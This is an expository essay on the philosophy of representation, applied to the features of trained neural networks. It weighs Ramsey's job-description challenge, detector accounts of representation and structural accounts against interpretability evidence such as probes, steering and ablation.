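# Are the Features of Neural Networks Detectors or Structural Representations?

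## What are network features, and what is the job-description challenge?

A representation is a state or structure that stands for something else and that some system uses as standing for it. For decades, cognitive scientists have explained thought and behaviour by positing representations in the head. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now describe patterns of numbers inside a trained model in the same way. They say that one pattern represents a bridge, another a date, and another the position in a board game. Philosophers disagree about when it is right to call something a representation, and everyday objects can show why.

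A smoke alarm and a street map both carry information. The map clearly stands in for a town, but it is much less clear that the alarm stands in for anything. A traveller can use the map in place of the town. While still fifty miles away, she traces a route on it, notices that one road stops at the river, and tries another, which she walks the next day. If the alarm is wired to a sprinkler, smoke closes a circuit and water comes out without anyone having to hear the alarm. The circuit's state correlates very reliably with the presence of smoke, and an engineer could learn something about the room by inspecting it, but nothing in the system uses the circuit as a substitute for the smoke.

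### Content and function

The philosopher William Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, argued that cognitive science had largely lost track of this kind of difference. He asked what a theory of the mind without representations would look like. Presumably it would describe inner mechanisms that enter particular states when particular inputs arrive. But on one popular usage, a state represents any input it responds to, so even this theory would count as representational. Ramsey took this as a sign that something had gone badly wrong. The claim that the mind works by representing the world should be one that could turn out to be false, and we cannot express such a claim with a word that covers every inner cause of behaviour.

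Ramsey's remedy is the job-description challenge, under which anyone who posits a representation inside a system must explain what the state does there that amounts to representing. He gives the example of a biologist who reports finding a pump in some organic process but, when asked how it pumps, answers that it only absorbs a certain chemical, which makes it a sponge. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, puts a similar question to an imaginary kidney specialist who holds that kidneys use representations to filter blood. The specialist's account of nephrons and hormones may be entirely correct and still give no reason to call any of it representing.

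Four terms make the challenge easier to state. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that represents something, such as the paper and ink of the map. The target is what the vehicle represents, which here is the town. The content is how the vehicle presents the target as being, such as having a station north of the river. If the station is south of the river, the map's target is still the town, but its content is false. The consumer is whatever reads the vehicle and acts on it. For the map, this is the traveller; in a brain or a network, it would have to be a later part of the same system.

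A representation must have content, and it must function as a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, treats content and function as separate questions, and only the question about function is the job-description challenge. Ramsey illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, which explains why the needle carries information about north rather than about the weather. Someone could understand this dependence fully without knowing that people use compasses to navigate.

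The best-known philosophical theories here are theories of content, which respond to a puzzle that Jerry Fodor pressed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells it with dogs and horses. Suppose that dogs cause a certain brain state, and that in poor light a horse sometimes causes it too. Why does the state mean *dog*, which makes the horse case a mistake, rather than *dog or horse-in-poor-light*, which would make neither case a mistake? Fodor answered that the dependence is asymmetric, since horses trigger the state only because dogs do, but dogs don't trigger it because horses do. Fred Dretske held that a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it has this function because the system came to rely on it to indicate that thing. Ruth Millikan explained a state's content by what the state evolved to help an organism respond to.

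If one of these theories is right, it fixes what a representation is about. It may still fail to pick out the representations. Morgan gives the example of adrenaline, which has the biological function of readying the body for strenuous activity. Millikan's account implies that the flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for such activity, but readying a body for action seems no more like representing than filtering blood does. Ramsey is kinder to Dretske, who did try to say in mechanical terms what functioning as a representation involves. His complaint there is that a mere detector could play the role Dretske describes. (A detector, or in Ramsey's vocabulary a receptor, is a state that responds reliably to a condition and triggers a suitable effect.)

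### What the job is

Ramsey thinks we should look to ordinary usage for the job description, and Morgan draws three marks of representation from Ramsey's discussion. First, a representation is about something, as the belief that Columbus is the capital of Ohio is about a city and a state. Second, it can be wrong, as beliefs and maps often are. Third, its content affects what it causes. In Morgan's example, I may greet someone warmly if I represent them as a friend, but I will behave quite differently if I represent them as my nemesis.

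As Sprevak (2011) points out in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey's argument depends mostly on the third mark. If a state's content makes no difference, "causal relay" describes the state equally well. The third mark is also the vaguest. Many theories ground content in history or in relations to distant objects, and it is hard to see how either could affect what happens inside a head. Ramsey deliberately leaves the word "relevant" open for this reason. On Sprevak's reading, content can be relevant either to how the system works or to the best explanation of how it works. The second condition is easier to satisfy, and much of the later dispute is about how much easier.

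The street map represents the town because somebody reads it. Ramsey imagines driftwood that has washed up on an empty beach in an arrangement that happens to chart a course to a nearby lake. The driftwood represents nothing until a person uses it as a map. But a state inside a mind has no such person to read it. If a little reader in the brain interpreted the brain's maps, it would need representations of its own to understand them, and then a further reader to interpret those. To avoid this regress, which Ramsey takes from Daniel Dennett, the account has to describe the use of a representation in terms of parts and causes, with no part that already understands anything.

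An account of representation explains too little if it relies on an unexplained capacity to interpret. But if it reduces representing to something like "responds to its cause", then thermostats and immune systems count as representing too. Ward calls the requirement to avoid both problems the Goldilocks Constraint.

Ramsey approaches the challenge by analogy. He takes something that everyone agrees is a representation, works out what it does for its user, and asks whether an inner structure does the same thing for a consumer that is only a mechanism. He borrows Charles Peirce's classification of representations into icons, which resemble their objects in structure (maps, diagrams); indices, which have a causal or lawlike link to their objects (tree rings, alarms); and symbols, which represent by convention (words). Ramsey argues that something can work as an icon inside a mechanical system,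 but not as an index or a symbol.

Ramsey decides whether something is a representation by comparing it with familiar examples rather than by applying a definition, because he thinks the available definitions let in too much. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that one thing designates another, relative to a process, if the process takes the first thing as input and its behaviour then depends on the second. Ramsey replies that his digestion takes in a beer and then behaves in a way that depends on his lunch, yet the beer does not designate his lunch. He admits that comparing cases with familiar examples is a judgment call.

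Some philosophers reject the method. Robert Rupert, whom Ward cites, argues that a theoretical term in science need not match its everyday meaning. Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, warn that applying assumptions about maps and signs to brains and AI systems creates many difficulties. Both points are reasonable, since a network may contain nothing much like a map. But Ramsey has a good reply to the first. Scientists who call a state a representation go on to use the ordinary notion when, for example, they explain a system's mistakes by saying that it misrepresented the world. Anyone who wants to use that explanation has to show that the state is the kind of thing that can be false. Someone who uses "representation" only as a label for inner activity doesn't have to show this, but should not then explain mistakes as misrepresentation.

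Ward finds near consensus that a representation is something that stands in for something else, and no settled view of what standing in requires.

### Directions in activation space

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from earlier numbers using weights learned in training. This list is called an activation vector. A layer with three units has activation vectors with three entries, so one can picture each vector as a point in three-dimensional space. A layer in a large language model has thousands of units, but the geometry works the same way. The space of all the activation vectors a layer could hold is its activation space.

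A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units encode properties such as *red* or *vertical edge*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) explains that many researchers now think larger networks spread each feature over many units, so that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. These directions may be only roughly perpendicular, which allows a layer to encode more features than it has units.

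Suppose a layer has three units, and the feature "this text mentions a bridge" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). We can read the feature off an activation vector by multiplying the vector and the direction entry by entry and adding up the results. This sum is the dot product, and it measures how far the vector extends in that direction.

- A sentence about a bridge produces the vector (3, 4, 1). The dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5.
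- A sentence about soup produces the vector (4, −3, 2). The dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) + 0 × 2 = 0.

The first unit is more active for the soup than for the bridge, so anyone who watched that unit alone would be misled. The direction separates the two sentences cleanly. Units multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, so a later unit with incoming weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0 would compute the same sum and be a consumer of the encoding.

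In a real network, researchers have to find the direction. One way is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from the activations. They run the network on many sentences, some about bridges and some not, record the vectors, and fit the direction whose dot product with the vectors best separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses that direction.

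To test what an activation does, researchers change it on purpose and watch the output. This is called an intervention. In steering, they add a direction to the activation. Adding five times the bridge direction to the soup vector gives (7, 1, 2), whose dot product with the direction is now 5. If the model begins to write about bridges, something downstream responds to that change. In ablation, they remove the direction instead. Subtracting five times the bridge direction from the bridge vector leaves (0, 0, 1), and the dot product drops to zero. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another.

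### What the evidence for "representation" consists of

As a first approximation, Williams and colleagues describe a feature as a correspondence between something inside the model and some external condition, which the model exploits to carry out a task. They also note that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the direction inside the model and sometimes for the property of the input. The direction is a vehicle, and the property is part of its content. Confusing the two makes it easy to assume that someone who has found a direction also knows what it represents.

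Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the usual evidence with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature is sensitive, because it responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. It is also specific, because it activates most strongly only when the bridge is present in the input. Finally, it has causal effects. When researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

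More recent work follows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, which track the emotional tone of a conversation and influence what the model writes.

This is strong evidence that something in the network responds to the bridge and affects the output. But the smoke alarm would pass the same tests. Its circuit is sensitive to smoke and fairly specific to it, though burnt toast can also set it off. Pressing its test button is an intervention that makes the alarm behave as if there were smoke. Correlation and causal effect, even together, therefore do not show whether the bridge feature is a stand-in or a relay. The job-description challenge applies to network features because the usual evidence leaves this question open.

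Engineers can still use "representation" in its ordinary sense of an internal encoding that a model can operate on. Landau and Keren defend this use, but argue that stronger claims about what models represent need more support. Researchers would have to identify the vehicles of representation, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and account for their causal role in the model's processing. Philosophers have already changed some experiments by asking for this kind of evidence. When probes seemed to recover a language model's "beliefs" from its activations, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state has to drive appropriate behaviour to count as a belief. According to Williams and colleagues, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then took steps to test by intervention whether the directions they had found played such a role.

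Researchers have studied three kinds of encoding most closely. The first is single features, which they often extract with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The second is feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space along which a model encodes a quantity such as a date or a count. The third is encodings of a whole domain, such as the board in a game-playing model or the locations of cities in a language model. A single direction looks more like the alarm and an encoding of a whole board more like the map, but the driftwood on the beach also had the structure of a map, and nobody used it as one. So for each kind of encoding, we need to find out what the later layers do with it.

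## Why would a mere detector not be a representation?

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues recorded signals travelling from a frog's eyes to its brain. They found nerve fibres that fired when a small dark object moved through part of the frog's view and hardly responded to anything else. Frogs mostly eat small, dark, moving things, so people came to call these cells bug detectors. Many also say that a cell's firing represents a bug. Neuroscientists talk the same way about the edge detectors that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. Each of these cells fires when an edge at a particular angle crosses a particular spot in the cat's view.

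Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that responding reliably to something isn't a way of representing it, and that researchers in neuroscience, neural-network modelling and animal behaviour have long assumed otherwise. He accepts that the cells respond as reported, but thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that they represent what they detect.

The crudest form of the idea Ramsey attacks is that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. This would count far too many things as representations. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* gives some of the consequences that Ramsey finds absurd, such as smoke representing fire and rusting iron representing the presence of water and oxygen. The crude idea also faces Fodor's puzzle about dogs and horses. The frog's cells fire at a moving BB pellet as readily as at a fly, so they would represent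 *fly or pellet*.

### Dretske's stronger notion

Fred Dretske tried to repair the idea, and Ramsey argues mostly against the repaired version. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets out that version in two parts.

The first part is indication. Write V for the state of the detector and T for the condition it is supposed to be about. Dretske originally required that P(T|V) = 1, meaning that whenever V occurs, T is certain to hold. The frog's cell fails this test as soon as there are pellets about, since the only thing its firing then guarantees is *fly or pellet*. So he relaxed the requirement to

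P(T|V) > P(T),

which says that T is more probable given V than it would otherwise be. Suppose a fly is within reach at 2 moments in every 100, but at 80 out of every 100 moments when the cell fires. Then P(T) is 0.02 and P(T|V) is 0.8, and the firing indicates a fly even though one firing in five is a false alarm.

Indication alone is not enough for representation. The level of the sea indicates the position of the moon, as Facchin points out, but nobody thinks the sea represents the moon. The second part of Dretske's account is therefore recruitment, which requires that V have its place in the system because it indicates T. Frogs whose fly-indicating cells were connected to their tongues ate better and left more offspring, which is why today's frogs have the connection. Pellets never fed a frog, so they played no part in this history. The cell is supposed to indicate flies, so firing at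 a pellet is an error. In this case the recruitment happened through natural selection, but it can also happen through learning or design.

Recruitment also gives Dretske an account of how content could matter to behaviour. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga explains this account by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause explains why something happens now. For example, a fly passes, the frog's cell fires, and its tongue shoots out. A structuring cause explains why the firing leads to a tongue strike at all. For the frog, that cause is the past link between firing and flies. Dretske thought that what a state indicates could be a structuring cause of behaviour, but only for connections that an individual learns. Artiga sees no good reason for this restriction.

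Trained networks fit Dretske's standard fairly well. Training strengthens the connections that reduce a network's errors. If a unit comes to drive the answer "bridge" because its activity correlates with bridges, then learning has recruited it for what it indicates. So whether Ramsey has an answer to Dretske matters a good deal for networks.

### The shade tree and the firing pin

Ramsey answers that a system can use something because it responds reliably, yet not use it as a representation. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, recounts one of his examples. Ramsey plants a tree in his backyard for shade. The tree's shadow depends on the position of the sun, so it indicates where the sun is, and he chose the tree's location because of that dependence. But he only uses the shadow to sit in. A neighbour who told the time by the same shadow would be using it to represent the sun's position.

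According to Akagi, the example challenges a principle that Dretske needs: if a system incorporates a component because the component carries information, then the component's function is to carry information. This can fail because a tree can benefit from the effects of responding to the sun even if it doesn't use the information that the response carries.

Ramsey's other example is the firing pin of a gun. In Dretske's terms, as Facchin explains, someone is more likely to have pulled the trigger if the pin is touching the cartridge than if it isn't, and gun makers include the pin because of this relation. The pin meets both of Dretske's conditions, yet it represents nothing. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat is a similar case. Its two metals expand at different rates, so it bends as the room cools and closes the furnace circuit. Whether it is I-shaped or coiled, the strip is a link in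 the causal chain from a cold room to a lit furnace. The firing pin is probably the more persuasive example, because nobody reads anything off a firing pin, while people are used to reading temperatures off instruments and may feel that the strip represents the temperature.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. A state functions as a representation only if its content helps to explain what it does in its system.
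2. The reliable link between a condition, a detector and an effect fully explains what the detector does, even if the system recruited the detector because of that link.
3. A link of the same kind explains what a firing pin does, and a firing pin represents nothing.
4. So being a recruited detector is not enough to make a state a representation.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson describes the task as separating cases where information is an important part of the explanation from cases where it is "simply along for the ride". Ramsey puts detectors in the second group.

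### What it would cost to count detectors

Someone might shrug and say that firing pins represent after all. Facchin collects three reasons that philosophers have given for not doing so.

One worry is panrepresentationalism, the view that anything which reliably coordinates with its surroundings represents them. The worry applies only to content that a thing has without people assigning it. People can agree that a mug stands for Napoleon, and a theory of the mind doesn't have to explain that. But if the metal strip in a thermostat has content of its own, there is almost no line left between what represents and what doesn't.

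Another problem is that the notion of representation would no longer be psychological. Psychologists who explain thought by representations mean to say something distinctive about minds, which they wouldn't be doing if door locks and guns had representations too. Ward reports Ramsey's fear that the theory would be reduced to the "remarkably boring thesis" that specific conditions trigger the states involved in cognition.

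The remaining problem is that calling a detector a representation explains nothing extra. Someone who knows how the strip bends and what circuit it closes learns nothing more from being told that it represents the temperature. Facchin compares this to calling a battery a representation of how long a machine can keep running. The description is redundant, and it could also mislead researchers into asking how the battery encodes its content instead of how it stores energy. Grush (2008), in his review *Representation Reconsidered*, notes that Ramsey also discusses a case in which treating a receptor as a representation is misleading as well as superfluous.

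These problems are not equally serious. Someone committed to a liberal view of representation can accept the first. The second has lost some of its force because of Ramsey's own later work. *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (Ramsey 2015) argues that we shouldn't define cognition by representation, and if that is right, finding representations outside minds needn't be a problem for anyone. The explanatory problem is the serious one, and it is the same point as step 2 of the argument.

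### Hidden units and weights

Connectionists, who model the mind with artificial neural networks, have talked about hidden units (those between a network's input and its output) much as neuroscientists talk about the frog's cells. They find the input patterns or small features that drive a unit most strongly, and say that the unit represents them. Ramsey holds that such units are receptors, and that we would lose nothing by describing them as causal mediators, which pass activity along in a way that happens to produce good answers.

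This led him to suspect that cognitive science was drifting back towards behaviourism while keeping the vocabulary of representation, because connectionism and neuroscience were displacing older theories that did posit internal models. In a comparison that Morgan repeats, he likened the field to astronomers who kept talking about celestial spheres after Copernicus had left the spheres with no function.

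In *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a critical review on a philosophy blog, Piccinini read Ramsey as endorsing connectionism and with it the elimination of mental representations. Ramsey replied in the comments that there are no such representations if connectionist models of the kind he discusses are correct, and that someone who finds this incredible may treat it as a reason to doubt the models. He added that he sees himself as defending representationalism against "creeping deflationism".

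Ramsey's argument is weakest in assuming that hidden units can only be receptors. Grush objects that Ramsey ties each kind of representation to a style of modelling, when nothing prevents a neural network from containing an internal model. Morgan reports a related reply from other philosophers, who note that the distances between patterns of hidden activity in a trained network can mirror similarities among the things it classifies. A layer might then do something that none of its units does alone. So Ramsey's verdict holds for a unit that only responds and passes activity on, but whether a given network contains anything more is an empirical question.

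Ramsey makes a separate objection to "tacit" representation. People say that a network that sorts birds from bats knows the differences between them, and that this knowledge is implicit in its connection weights, even though no line of code lists those differences. Grush describes this as the reverse of the receptor notion. A receptor supposedly represents what reliably causes it, while a tacit representation reliably causes a certain performance. Ramsey thinks the right word for this is "disposition". If dispositions were representations, then in two of the examples Tonneau repeats, copy machines would know how to collate papers and a vase would represent the fact that it will break if hit hard enough.

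Morgan thinks Ramsey's charge wrongly assumes that information must sit in one place to be explicit, like a word on a page. An ordinary computer may scatter a data structure across its memory, and the pieces make up that structure only because of how the processor reads them. So something can be a representation even if it is spread out and shows up only in what the system is disposed to do. This seems right, but it helps only where something reads the information. A processor fetches a data structure and operates on it, whereas a network's weights are more like the wiring through which its activity flows. Ramsey's charge stands if the only evidence that a network "represents" some fact is that its answers fit the fact. But the charge doesn't count against the claim that a later layer reads a particular pattern of activations.

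### Detecting as one part of the job

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that detecting is not sufficient for representing. A state that detects may still represent because of something else about it. Sprevak makes this point against Ramsey, who rejects the receptor notion only as an account of function. A cell could get its content from what it indicates and count as a representation because of how the rest of the system uses it. Sprevak's example is a face detector. Neuroscientists usually take it to be part of a wider model of the world, in which its activity stands in for a face when the animal works out what to do.

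Piccinini goes further. He thinks that something like recruited indication is probably the best foundation for a full theory of representation, and that even internal models need shoring up with it. Morgan agrees with Ramsey that receptors are too thin to count as mental representations, but he concludes that we need a richer notion, and sees no reason to give up on representations altogether. (He also argues that detectors are themselves a kind of structural representation, which would undo Ramsey's contrast from the other side.)

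Ramsey could accept much of what Sprevak says, because he already allows that an element of an internal model represents by being part of the model. In Sprevak's example, the face detector counts as a representation because of the model around it, and the same cell wired straight to a muscle would not. A defender of detectors therefore needs evidence about the parts of the system that receive the cell's signal, rather than more evidence that the cell fires only for faces.

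### Detectors in animals

Akagi argues that whether a detector is a representation depends on the system it belongs to. On his account, a state represents a condition if the condition regularly causes it and the state is part of a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. Whether a system counts as an organism depends on how people see it. To see something as an organism is to attribute goals and behaviour to it, and to believe that the behaviour serves those goals and is produced by mechanisms inside the system. We readily see frogs this way, so the frog's bug detector is a representation. Its content is *fly* because flies feed a frog and pellets don't. Guns are very hard to see this way, so the firing pin is not a representation. Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans around an MIT laboratory, falls in between, and Akagi expects people to be about as willing to attribute representations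 to it as they are to attribute goals to it.

Akagi's account describes well how scientists talk, and he says that he is explaining when people ascribe representations, not what makes those ascriptions true. As an answer to Ramsey it is odd, because it places the difference between the frog's cell and the firing pin entirely outside them. Suppose an engineer moves a thermostat's strip into Herbert, so that the robot heads for a warmer room when the strip bends. The strip would begin to count as representing the cold, although it does just what it did on the wall. Whether a feature of an artificial network counted as a representation would depend on whether the observer was inclined to see the network as having goals, and people differ a lot about that.

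Artiga defends detectors without any such condition. He holds that many of them are full-blown representations, and that a theory should welcome this result. Ruth Millikan accepts detectors only as a limiting case of representation, in the way that zero is a number. Artiga's main example is a cricket that bats hunt by echolocation. About a quarter of the receptor cells in its ears respond mainly to high frequencies, including ultrasound. These cells excite a neuron called AN2, and when AN2 fires, the cricket steers away. Experimenters found that AN2's firing was both necessary and sufficient for the turn.

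Artiga argues that the cricket neuron AN2 does what we expect of a representation. Its content helps explain how crickets escape from bats. Treating it as a representation also led researchers to ask which aspect of its firing carries the content, and they found that bursts, but not isolated spikes, predict the cricket's turns. Finally, it can be wrong, since it may fire when no bat is there.

The point about research is not very convincing, because someone who thought of AN2 as a relay would also want to know which firing patterns move the cricket. The point about error looks stronger. Artiga asks why a male moth flies into a trap baited with pheromone. No female is present to cause the flight, so present causes seem to leave part of it unexplained, and he completes the explanation by saying that the moth's inner state falsely represents a female. But suppose a gun goes off when someone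 drops it. The pin has struck the cartridge, which normally happens only when someone pulls the trigger. We can explain the accident by saying how the pin works and why gun makers put it there, without adding that the pin falsely represented a pulled trigger. The moth's history seems to explain its flight in the same way.

Artiga replies to such objections that an explanation by causes, functions and correlations doesn't compete with an explanation by content, because on theories like Millikan's, having content consists in having the right functions and correlations. That may well be true of content, but Ramsey asked whether the state functions as a representation, and a theory that assigns content even to a gun's firing pin doesn't answer that question.

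A better objection comes from Ramsey's theory itself. Besides internal models, he accepts "input-output" representations, the intermediate values that parts of a computing system pass to one another. We can't understand one part of a calculator as an adder unless we take the states that go in and out of it to stand for numbers. Artiga says that, similarly, we can't see how the cricket computes an escape unless we take some cells to stand for ultrasound and AN2 to stand for a bat. Ramsey also describes the early visual system as turning representations of shading into representations of shape, and some of the states involved look like detectors. This is a difficulty for him, though it may count against input-output representations more than in favour of detectors. Tonneau notes that Ramsey himself came to doubt whether input-output representations play a representational role, and Morgan finds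 Ramsey's case for them unconvincing.

Nicholas Shea adds the requirement that the system be able to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, which many detectors can't do. Artiga answers that such robustness would make the cricket's escapes more reliable but wouldn't make AN2's content more explanatory.

Ward's work on states that direct behaviour suggests why robustness might matter after all. She asks when such a state represents something to be done, and first rules out what she calls triggers, the output-side counterpart of receptors. A motor neuron in the spine makes a muscle contract, but it doesn't represent the command to contract. A state in the premotor cortex that leads a monkey to grasp is different, because it can bring about a grasp with different fingers, from different starting positions, and on objects that are slippery or awkwardly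 shaped. When we say that this state represents grasping, we identify what stays the same while the movements vary. If a state prompts the same movement every time, a plain causal explanation is enough. Ward also requires that fine-grained changes in the state make fine-grained differences to the outcome. Brain states that keep the body balanced contribute to throwing a ball, but that doesn't make them represent throwing.

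She takes no side on whether receptors represent, but she thinks that attributing content to states that carry information about the world is justified in the same way, by helping to explain how a system keeps something constant while its circumstances vary. By this standard, AN2 is a poor candidate, because it responds to one kind of sound and triggers one manoeuvre. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does better on the input side, because such varied inputs activate it, but this doesn't settle how varied its uses are in later layers.

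## What makes an internal structure a structural representation?

Ramsey thinks an internal model can do the job of a representation, and a mere detector can't, because a system can consult the model in place of the thing it models. He calls such a model an S-representation, though many later writers call it a structural representation. Morgan traces the modern form of the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out actions in the model and react to situations before they arose. To apply this idea to a brain or a neural network, we need to know what it takes for something inside the system to share a structure with something outside, and for the system to use that shared structure.

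### A map with four points

Suppose a town has a station, a market, a bridge and a church. One road runs from the station to the market, another from the market to the bridge, and a third from the bridge to the church. A sketch map has four dots, a, b, c and d, with ink lines from a to b, b to c and c to d. We can pair a with the station, b with the market, c with the bridge and d with the church.

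Four dots make six pairs. Lines join a–b, b–c and c–d, and roads join the matching places. No line joins a–c, a–d or b–d, and no road directly joins the matching places. So the map is accurate for all six pairs.

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the general definition, which he takes from Nicholas Shea. Write V for a relation among the vehicles (here, *joined by a line*) and H for a relation among things in the world (*joined by a road*). There is a structural correspondence if some function f takes each vehicle to a thing in the world so that, for every two vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

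V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

The double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false. V and H can be quite different relations. On many sea charts, for example, *darker blue than* corresponds to *deeper than*. This answers the old objection that mental images can't represent by resemblance because an image of an orange isn't orange. The image and the fruit only have to share a pattern of relations.

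The sketch map is isomorphic to the four places. An isomorphism pairs the items on the two sides one to one and leaves none out on either side. Real maps are rarely isomorphic to what they represent, so many philosophers require only a homomorphism, which Morgan describes as a structure-preserving mapping that can take several vehicles to one thing and can leave things out. Suppose the mapmaker prints the station a second time near the edge of the sheet, as a dot e with its own line to b, and omits the town's mill. Both a and e now correspond to the station. The formula still holds for every pair of dots, including a and e, because no line joins them and no road joins the station to itself. The map is no longer isomorphic to the town, but it is still homomorphic to it and just as useful for getting to the church.

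The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that if a map resembles a town, the town resembles the map, yet the town doesn't represent the map. The weaker notion also helps here, because a homomorphism need not run in both directions. But everything is still homomorphic to itself, and maps don't normally represent themselves.

### Why correspondence is cheap

A much worse problem is that correspondences are everywhere. We can number four mugs from four different kitchens and pair them with the station, the market, the bridge and the church. We can then define a relation that holds only between mugs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The mugs now correspond to the town as perfectly as the map does. Any other four objects would work too, and so would any other pairing if we changed which mugs the relation holds between.

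Morgan gives the example of a New York subway map, which reflects how the stops connect. The map might also reflect how some population of neurons in your brain connects, but it doesn't represent those neurons. We can explain why by appealing to what the map's makers and readers intend, but there is nobody inside a head or a network to intend anything.

Ramsey's own answer was that what we want to explain determines what the model represents. If a theory posits an inner map to explain how a rat finds its way home, the map represents the rat's surroundings because the theory is about how the rat navigates them. Morgan objects that content would then depend on observers, and a rat's map would not represent anything in particular until scientists studied the rat. This objection seems right. Morgan also finds the beginnings of a better answer in Ramsey, which is that causal relations narrow down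 what the map could represent. The rat's surroundings shape the map, and the map guides the rat through them.

### Using the correspondence

In Shea's detailed version of this answer, a system can exploit a correspondence only if two conditions hold. First, its processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, meaning that the same relation has the same kind of effect wherever it occurs, as when a traveller treats every line on the map as a road she can take. Second, the things at the other end of the correspondence must matter for what the system has to do. The system actually exploits the correspondence when the correspondence helps to explain how the system succeeds. The mugs fail the first condition because no process responds to whether two mugs are on the list.

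Vervet monkeys' alarm calls, which differ by predator, aren't structural representations either. Facchin retells an example of Shea's in which taller predators get higher-pitched calls. (This is a stipulation, not a finding about vervets.) *Higher in pitch* then corresponds to *taller*, and monkeys can hear differences in pitch, whereas the relation among the mugs can't be detected in this way. But a monkey responds only to the call it hears. It doesn't compare that call with the others, and nothing it does depends on which predator is taller. If evolution had shuffled the pitches and the monkeys still responded properly to each call, they would be just as safe.

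Ramsey uses a toy car, adapted from the philosopher Robert Cummins, as an example of a mechanism that does use a correspondence. The car has to get through an S-shaped course without sensors for the walls. It contains an S-shaped groove, and a pin travels along the groove as the car moves forward. Where the groove bends left, the pin moves left and turns the front wheels left. The car gets through because the bends in the groove come in the same order and proportions as the bends in the course. The groove works as a map without anyone having to read it, which is what the job-description challenge requires.

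Shea adds the qualification that the pin has to keep pace with the car, which it does because the turning wheels drive it. If the car instead detected its location afresh at every moment and moved the pin to the matching spot, each spot in the groove would work as a separate instruction, and the distances between spots would no longer matter.

The standard biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with place cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. By itself, this makes the cells good location detectors. But cells for nearby spots also tend to activate each other, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, hold that this co-activation pattern resembles the layout of the rat's surroundings. The cells can also fire in sequence while the rat is asleep or planning a route, and the sequences match routes it could take. Perhaps the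 rat runs through several routes to food and picks the shortest. If so, co-activation between cells stands in for nearness between places, and the rat's choice depends on it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say only that the sequences presumably serve as a basis for planning.

### Four conditions taken from maps

In earlier work, Gładziejewski developed the comparison with maps into four conditions for structural representation, all of which the traveller's street map meets. Facchin considers this the most demanding account of structural representation available.

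First, the vehicle has to be structurally similar to its target, as the map's dots and lines are to the town's places and roads. Second, the system has to use that similarity to guide its actions towards the target. The traveller goes from the station to the church by way of the market because of how the lines connect the dots. This second condition also answers the rest of Goodman's complaint, because she uses the map to get around the town and not the other way round.

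Next, the vehicle has to be decouplable, meaning that the system can use it while the target isn't controlling it. The map is strongly decoupled from the town when the traveller plans her walk from fifty miles away, because she has no causal contact with the town. It is only weakly decoupled when she uses it in the market, because the town affects her through her eyes but doesn't alter the ink. Finally, the system must be able to detect the vehicle's errors. If the map leads the traveller to a river with no bridge, she can conclude that the map is wrong and stop trusting it.

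The condition about errors is the most doubtful of the four. A vehicle can be wrong without anyone being able to notice, and Facchin reports that some philosophers would drop the condition, though he sees no reason to. Ramsey's car is a useful test case. On the wrong course it will hit a wall, and nothing inside it will register that the groove was to blame. So the groove fails Gładziejewski's list, although Ramsey treats it as a representation. A traveller who never discovers that her map is out of date still seems to be using a map. It is probably better to treat error detection as the mark of a more capable system than as part of what representing is. (Critics, including Facchin himself, attack the list from the other side and argue that some detectors meet all four conditions.)

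### Does similarity cause anything?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also hold that structural similarity can literally cause success, so that talk of an inner map is more than a convenient way for us to summarise what a rat does. They use the philosopher James Woodward's sense of "cause", in which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y. Here X is how well the vehicle matches its target, and Y is how well the system does at its task. If the system exploits the match, improving the match should improve performance, and damaging it should make performance worse.

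We can try this on the four-point map. Suppose the traveller wants to make each of the six possible trips between two places. For each trip she picks the shortest route on the map, and the trip succeeds if every road on that route exists in the town. We keep the town the same but misplace one line on the map, and then two.

| Lines on the map | Pairs of dots that match the town | Trips that succeed |
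|---|---|---|
| a–b, b–c, c–d | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| a–b, b–c, a–d | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| a–b, a–c, a–d | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

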